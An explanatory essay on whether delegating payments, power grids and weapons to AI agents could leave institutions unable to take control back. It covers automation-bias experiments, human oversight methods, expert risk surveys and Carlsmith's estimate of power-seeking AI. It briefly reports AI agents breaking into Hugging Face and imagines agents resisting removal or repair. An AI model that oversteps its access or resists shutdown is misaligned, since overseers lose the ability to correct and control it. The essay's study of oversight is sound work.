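On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings could no longer support the plane. A stall warning sounded, but it stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to treat as valid. When he correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots had working controls and complete authority over the aircraft, but they didn't understand what it was doing.

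The bank's staff could face a similar problem if the agent stopped during a financial panic and left them with thousands of half-finished payments. They would have to take over after months in which they had little reason to follow the details.

Even on an ordinary day, people may also not understand an agent's decisions well enough to judge them. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks whose results people can check easily, such as a mathematical proof, from those that require laborious checking or a lot of trust. A payment agent does both kinds. Anyone can confirm that £5,000 reached the right supplier, but it is much harder to tell whether holding back £2 million from another bank avoided a loss or helped to start a panic.

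Even a clerk who suspects a mistake may say nothing. In aviation, a large gap in experience or rank, called a steep authority gradient, can stop a junior pilot from challenging a captain. Tomašev and colleagues worry that AI agents will be similarly reluctant to question instructions. People may also be reluctant to question agents, especially if an agent has a better record than they do and can give a convincing reason for any decision.

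### Do people follow bad advice?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested automation bias on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, the researchers then gave them advice that was right or wrong at random and was described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst. Participants could keep their answer or change it.

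People with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. This is a problem for institutions that assume a short introductory course prepares staff to supervise AI.

These figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so the experiment doesn't show that a quarter of people blindly obey AI. Participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than tossing a coin, so many had good reason to take advice.

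Soldiers might be better than the public at rejecting wrong AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Across all the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

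Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is doubtful. Judging by the number of trials, it appears to include many in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, so someone who sensibly kept that answer would be counted as rejecting the advice.

The comparison is still encouraging, and training may partly explain the difference. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with 52%, and they took the test three years later. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they couldn't show that training caused it.

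Real supervision is harder in one important way, because the AI in these experiments was often wrong, while a good payment agent might be right 999 times in 1,000. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more reliable agent may therefore have supervisors who are less attentive and less prepared for its rare mistakes.

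People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. To control a system effectively, people therefore need to know when to trust it as well as when to stop it.

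### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that helped choose human targets in Gaza. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man. The magazines also reported that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found the software was right about 90% of the time, and then approved it for wide use.

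The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the software as a database for comparing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. They say, based on later Washington Post reporting, that the army's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders were willing to accept.

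Outsiders can't settle this without the army's records. The officers described work they had done themselves, but they were anonymous and may have seen only part of the process. The army has an interest in denying that it approved killings so quickly, and a rule requiring careful review doesn't show that anyone followed it.

If the magazines are right, the hurry was largely a choice. A hundred analysts could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 46 working days, at an hour per name. The Patriot crews did not have the option of taking more time. If 10% of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and the army would have known roughly how many mistakes there were but not which names were wrong.

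If Kahn and colleagues are right, people kept more control than the magazines suggested, but the most important decision was how much certainty to require. Even an analyst who checked each name carefully would have been working within a limit that a commander had set. The commander would therefore be more responsible for the deaths, and a better review screen for analysts would have solved only part of the problem.

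### Can people still do the work?

Clinics have produced some of the best evidence on whether people lose skills when they work with AI. Late in 2021, four Polish endoscopy centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it for only some examinations. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

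The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started working with AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. After they started, they found one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations. The drop of six percentage points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, however, barely changed.

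The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal changes and differences between patients among the possible explanations. It found no other direct evidence that AI had made clinicians worse at working without it.

A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they used AI and 30.0% after it was removed. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

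Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. That would help a bank that planned a gradual return to manual work, but it would help less in a sudden failure, when staff would have to take over while still used to having the agent.

Neither study tested what happens when people stop doing a job altogether. The doctors held the instrument themselves, with or without AI. The clerks who used to run the bank's payment queue left three years ago, and some of their replacements have never released a payment.

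### Who takes the blame?

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described what she calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the human operator can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the crash of Air France 447, after which many people blamed the pilots and paid less attention to how automation had shaped what the pilots knew and could do.

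In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Investigators criticised her, but they found that Uber had also done too little to keep its drivers attentive and had disabled the car's original emergency braking system when Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

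She was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine for hours in case it made a mistake, which people are known to do badly. The clerk who approves 4,000 payments a day has a similar job. If the bank fires the clerk after a disaster and leaves the agent in place, her replacement will probably make the same mistake.

A law that requires human approval can make this worse, because it guarantees there will be someone to blame. It would be fairer, and probably safer, to ask first whether a competent person with the same time and information could have prevented the harm. If not, responsibility should move to whoever designed the job.

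### What can sampling, thresholds and delays restore?

The operator who can check only 240 of 10,000 decisions could choose them at random. If the agent makes mistakes in 1% of its decisions, that is 100 mistakes a shift, and she will find two or three of them on average. The chance that she finds at least one is

1 − 0.99^240 ≈ 0.91.

Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that an agent has become unreliable, but it is unlikely to stop a particular mistake. If one payment in the 10,000 would ruin the bank, she has a 97.6% chance of missing it.

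She could instead check every payment above a certain size. This would catch one enormous transfer but miss the small ones. If the agent may release payments of up to £10,000 without her, 9,760 of them could add up to nearly £98 million. An agent could also learn to split large payments into small ones because small ones go through faster. The bank would also need a limit on the total that the agent couldn't change.

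Delays help because mistakes can be reversed until the delay ends. Suppose the bank holds every payment for an hour and the agent approves 1,250 an hour. If staff notice a fault 40 minutes after it begins, they can cancel all the affected payments. If they notice after three hours, about 2,500 will already have gone out. A delay is therefore useful only if somebody is likely to find the problem before the delay ends.

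Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls for actions that people can't undo, such as making a trade, deleting a database or sending an email to someone outside the company. A bank could let its agent draft a thousand emails but hold any that ask customers to move their money. Since October 2024, British law has allowed banks to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

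These methods can restore much of the control people lose through lack of time, at least over payments. They help much less when a warship's crew has 30 seconds to stop a missile, and they don't help reviewers understand what they are looking at.

### What makes delegation reversible?

To take a job back from an agent, an institution needs people who can do the work and a manual process they have practised. It also needs suppliers it can replace, and the legal right and technical means to shut the agent down. Taking the job back can be slow when no replacement is ready, as the Pentagon's six-month deadline to stop using Anthropic's AI suggests.

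Control also requires more than being able to stop an agent. Chin and colleagues say people must be able to set goals and later change them. If the bank wants its agent to give less weight to preventing fraud and more to paying wages on time, it should be able to do so without shutting down payments or waiting for the supplier's next update.

A second supplier helps only if its system would keep working if the first one failed, so it shouldn't depend on the same AI model or data centre. The bank would also need its own copy of the payment records, in a form that another system or a clerk with a spreadsheet could use.

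Some institutions already pay to keep old skills alive.

| Who practises | What they do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| European airline pilots | Deal with failures in a check every six months, usually in a simulator | Several hundred dollars an hour for the simulator, plus the crew's time |
| US Navy officers | Find their position from the stars in case satellite navigation fails | A few hours of teaching at the Naval Academy, which restored the subject in 2015 after dropping it |
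| Toyota workers in Japan | Make some car parts by hand | Slower work, although the company said that what it learned cut waste on one production line by about 10% |
| Power stations in the eastern United States | Show each year that they can start without electricity from the grid | Tens of millions of dollars a year for the whole PJM region |

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, had to fall back on running production lines by hand and working from paper in March 2019, when hackers locked thousands of its computers. Luckily, some retired employees who remembered the old methods were still around and came back to show staff how. The company kept going without paying the ransom, but the attack cost it roughly $70 million.

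Practising manual payment checks would be much cheaper for the bank than keeping its whole payment department. Checking 10,000 payments in one shift, at two minutes each, would take 42 people. If 42 employees from other jobs ran the queue by hand one day a month, they would spend 504 working days a year on it, about the same as two or three full-time staff. Some payments would probably be late on those days, and customers would complain. That disruption is worth accepting, because a drill that causes none probably isn't testing very much.

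People can't take over every job manually. Nobody can balance a power grid by hand within a second or shoot down a supersonic missile by eye. The fallback for those jobs has to be simpler automation, such as a relay with fixed settings, and engineers need to keep it installed and tested. An institution that removes its old equipment to save money will find the handover to AI agents much harder to reverse than one that only switches the equipment off.

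### How did kings lose their power?

Kulveit, whose gradual disempowerment paper argues that institutions could stop serving people they no longer need, cites British history as an example of authority becoming nominal. Medieval kings had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the money. Today's king has almost no such power, though the country's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kulveit adds that the person officially in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they control it.

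A critic replied that kings didn't lose their power so quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was overthrown. American colonists won their independence in a war, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up most of their remaining powers peacefully, but they had seen what happened to kings who refused. On this view, the AI equivalent would be machines taking over some countries by force and others then surrendering, which is much closer to the traditional story of an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

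The critic did see one way persuasion had mattered. Most of the best writers were commoners, and kings and aristocrats who read them sometimes came to agree that the people should have more power. AI that produced most of what people read might have a similar influence. But the French court put up with Voltaire partly because few of its own supporters wrote as wittily, whereas people who wanted to keep control could use AI to make their own case just as entertaining.

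The critic seems right about how the change began. If AI followed the same path, people would see a violent struggle early on, while they still had a chance to respond. Kulveit's version fits the later history better. In November 1834, William IV legally dismissed Lord Melbourne's government. Its replacement, under Robert Peel, couldn't win votes in the House of Commons and resigned in April 1835, and the king had to take Melbourne back. No British monarch has dismissed a government since. The bank's board would be in much the same position if it shut down its payment agent on Monday and had to restart it by Friday because nobody else could pay the wages.

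## How likely is the whole sequence?

No published estimate seems to isolate the chance that people will hand finance, energy and weapons to AI agents and suffer a permanent catastrophe as a result. Estimates of several related risks range from well under 1% to more than 20%, in large part because researchers asked different questions.

### What did the 272 experts estimate?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers, and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, from a list of 24 AI risks, by spreading 100 percentage points across five levels of harm by 2030. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than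 a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably severe damage to something like democracy.

Two of the 24 risks are similar to gradual handover. "Loss of human agency", which 127 experts said they knew about, includes people delegating key decisions to AI. "Multi-agent risks", which 109 experts said they knew about, include cascading failures among AI systems that interact. In the study's overall results, the average probability of catastrophe is between 5% and 10% for each of these risks if governments and companies make practical, affordable safety efforts. Without new efforts, the figures would presumably be higher, but probably no more than about 18%, because the experts expected such efforts to cut most risks by 8 percentage points or less. For comparison, the figure for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5% without new efforts and 12% with them.

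One expert connected the two risks, suggesting that millions of agents might behave in ways nobody intended and that people would depend on them too heavily to "just turn it off". Another thought that interactions between agents mostly make other risks worse, and that proper controls could limit them.

These figures include disasters from which people would recover. The study's examples of catastrophe include several countries losing power, which, read literally, might cover the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, even though both countries had electricity again within a day. The scenario without new safety efforts leaves out the response that sceptics expect, so the lower figures test their view more fairly. The panel rated finance and national security among the most vulnerable sectors, but the study has no separate result for energy because it grouped electricity companies with shops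 and transport firms.

Saeri and colleagues also note that the panel may have been more worried than other experts because its members volunteered for a survey on AI risk, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have estimated probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for much worse disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people. On the other hand, the experts answered before the incidents of 2026. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the results a week after news of the Hugging Face break-in, but the last survey round had ended eight months earlier.

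Even someone who thinks the panel's figures are too high might want strong safeguards. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

### An older survey about what would go wrong

The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, published in 2021, went to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. It asked them to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of several explanations was. The options included both parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, a sudden takeover by one superintelligent system, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

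The median answer for each of these five was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. These numbers are estimates of each scenario's share of the risk, not of how likely a catastrophe is. A researcher who thought an AI catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening, and that Christiano's story about easily measured goals made up 12% of that risk, would give the story a 1.2% chance.

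The researchers also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, while most researchers gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. One of the survey's organizers later advised readers to treat the results with caution, partly because the scenarios overlapped. The survey is most useful as a record of how opinion was changing. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the sudden takeover, perhaps because other scenarios had come to seem more likely.

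### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether AI systems that seek power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He broke the question into steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
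| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

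Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest increases at several steps can double the estimate. For example, raising each of the first five probabilities by about a seventh, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 75%, is enough.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on a sudden takeover or on one system dominating the world, so it could apply to a gradual handover. But it covers only AI that seeks power, not agents that wreck a payment system by accident. Carlsmith thinks people could contain accidental damage more easily because the agents wouldn't try to stop them. His estimate also excludes gradual disempowerment without misalignment, which Davidson considers much less likely.

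His deadline is also 40 years later than the Delphi panel's. A disaster with a constant 1% chance of happening each year would have about a 5% chance of happening within five years and a 36% chance within 45. Two people who agree on the yearly risk could therefore give very different estimates because they used different deadlines.

### What happens when the steps are multiplied?

The numbers here illustrate the method and estimate nothing. Suppose each of the five claims in the handover scenario has a 50% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are. The chance of all five is

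0.5^5 ≈ 0.03,

or about 3%. If each has an 80% chance, the answer is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance that a bank loses effective control of its agents is nearer 50% or 80%, yet the final answer differs by a factor of ten.

Now suppose the whole sequence has a 3% chance in each of finance, energy and weapons. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is

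1 − 0.97^3 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9%. If they stand or fall together, it is still 3%.

If each system has a 3% chance of going wrong, linking them makes it less likely that at least one fails but more likely that all three do. The chance that all three fail is 0.03^3, or about 1 in 37,000, if they are independent, and 3% if they always fail together. For permanent damage, this chance probably matters more than the chance that at least one fails, because repairing one system is much easier while the other two still work.

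### When multiplication makes the risk look too small

Multiplying is correct only if each probability takes account of the earlier steps, and people find this hard to do. Suppose each of the five claims looks 50% likely on its own, but all of them depend on how strong competition turns out to be. If competition is strong, each has a 90% chance. If it is weak, each has a 10% chance. Strong and weak competition are equally likely, so each claim is still 50% likely overall. But the chance that all five are true is now

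0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 ≈ 0.30,

or about 30%, ten times the answer from simple multiplication.

Sceptics risk underestimating the danger when they treat public distrust, cautious institutions and visible failures as independent obstacles to the handover. If each independently had a 50% chance of failing to stop it, all three would fail only one time in eight. But one international crisis could weaken them all, making it more likely that they fail together. Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries had done so first, officials can suspend safety rules in an emergency, and a government at war may keep its failures secret.

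Links between steps can also reduce the risk. If an agent's early mistakes lead a bank to take back some of the agent's authority, a long run of failures is less likely than multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps would suggest. Sceptics who rely on warning shots make this argument. AI companies' response to the 2026 incidents gives it some support, but the Pentagon's response gives it very little.

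Defenders can go wrong by treating linked risks as separate. The Delphi panel gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without new safety efforts. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against assuming this, because they didn't ask about the risks jointly and the outcomes are probably correlated. The same disaster could also count under several headings. For example, a cyberattack by misaligned agents might involve dangerous capabilities, misalignment and multi-agent risks.

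### When a story makes the risk look too large

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part in a different survey of AI researchers and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that it asked about human extinction without specifying how it would happen. The survey's lead researcher replied that it is still important to know whether AI researchers are worried. Van Erven's complaint is reasonable, because people may be imagining different disasters when they answer, but describing a disaster in detail can also distort their answers.

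In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of people at a forecasting conference to estimate probabilities for the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability on average, although two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made the whole story easier to believe.

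In Christiano's story of the automated economy, the hundred extra cameras in the auditors' offices help a reader see how oversight could fail, but each such detail makes that exact story less likely. Defenders can reply that they aren't predicting the cameras, and that many other stories end the same way. Critch's retellings, in which different industries automate in a different order, guard against mistaking detail for likelihood better than one very detailed story would, but they don't show how likely the shared ending is.

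Vivid stories can also make sceptics too confident of recovery. They can easily picture an alarmed bank manager switching off an agent and calling back the clerks, and the quick recovery from the flash crash is reassuring. But the manager would find it harder to go back to manual work if the clerks had retired years ago.

People may also underestimate the risk of a slow handover because it is hard to picture. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may have found it easier to imagine a catastrophe from an attack than from gradual social change. If so, the panel's figures could be too low for loss of human agency and too high for weapons.

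### Where do the two sides differ most?

Both sides already expect capable agents, so another record score on a capability test should not change either side's view much. They disagree about delegation partly because they are thinking of different dates. Someone who expects institutions to take 40 years to delegate this much could accept most of the defenders' argument for 2070 and reject it for 2030.

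The disagreement about effective control is deeper, because Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions could delegate widely and still keep control, while defenders think they couldn't. Unannounced tests at banks that have let agents run payments for several years would help settle this. Suppose defenders expect 70% of these banks to fail when they have to work without their agents for a day, and sceptics expect 10%. With these figures, which are also invented, a failed test would be seven times as likely if the defenders were right, and a passed test three times as likely if the sceptics were. After two independent passes, someone who began undecided would be about 90% confident in the sceptics' view. Tests on quiet days should count for less, because they don't show what would happen in a panic.

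The largest disagreement is probably about whether people could repair the damage, and this question also has the least evidence. People have recovered from every blackout and financial failure on record, which favours the sceptics. But none of those cases involved AI agents that ran the failed system and resisted repair.

How long people take to notice and fix failures would be useful evidence. OpenAI took eight days to notice anything suspicious after its agents began breaking into Hugging Face. Sceptics should become more worried if such delays grow as agents take over more work, or if staff increasingly need other agents to make the repairs. They should change their minds substantially if an agent running part of a real payment system or grid resists removal and engineers need weeks to regain control. Defenders should lower their estimates if recovery keeps getting faster while delegation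 spreads. They should lower them further if an army withdraws a faulty autonomous system in the middle of a war and manages to fight on without it, because they expect competition to make withdrawal hardest in war.
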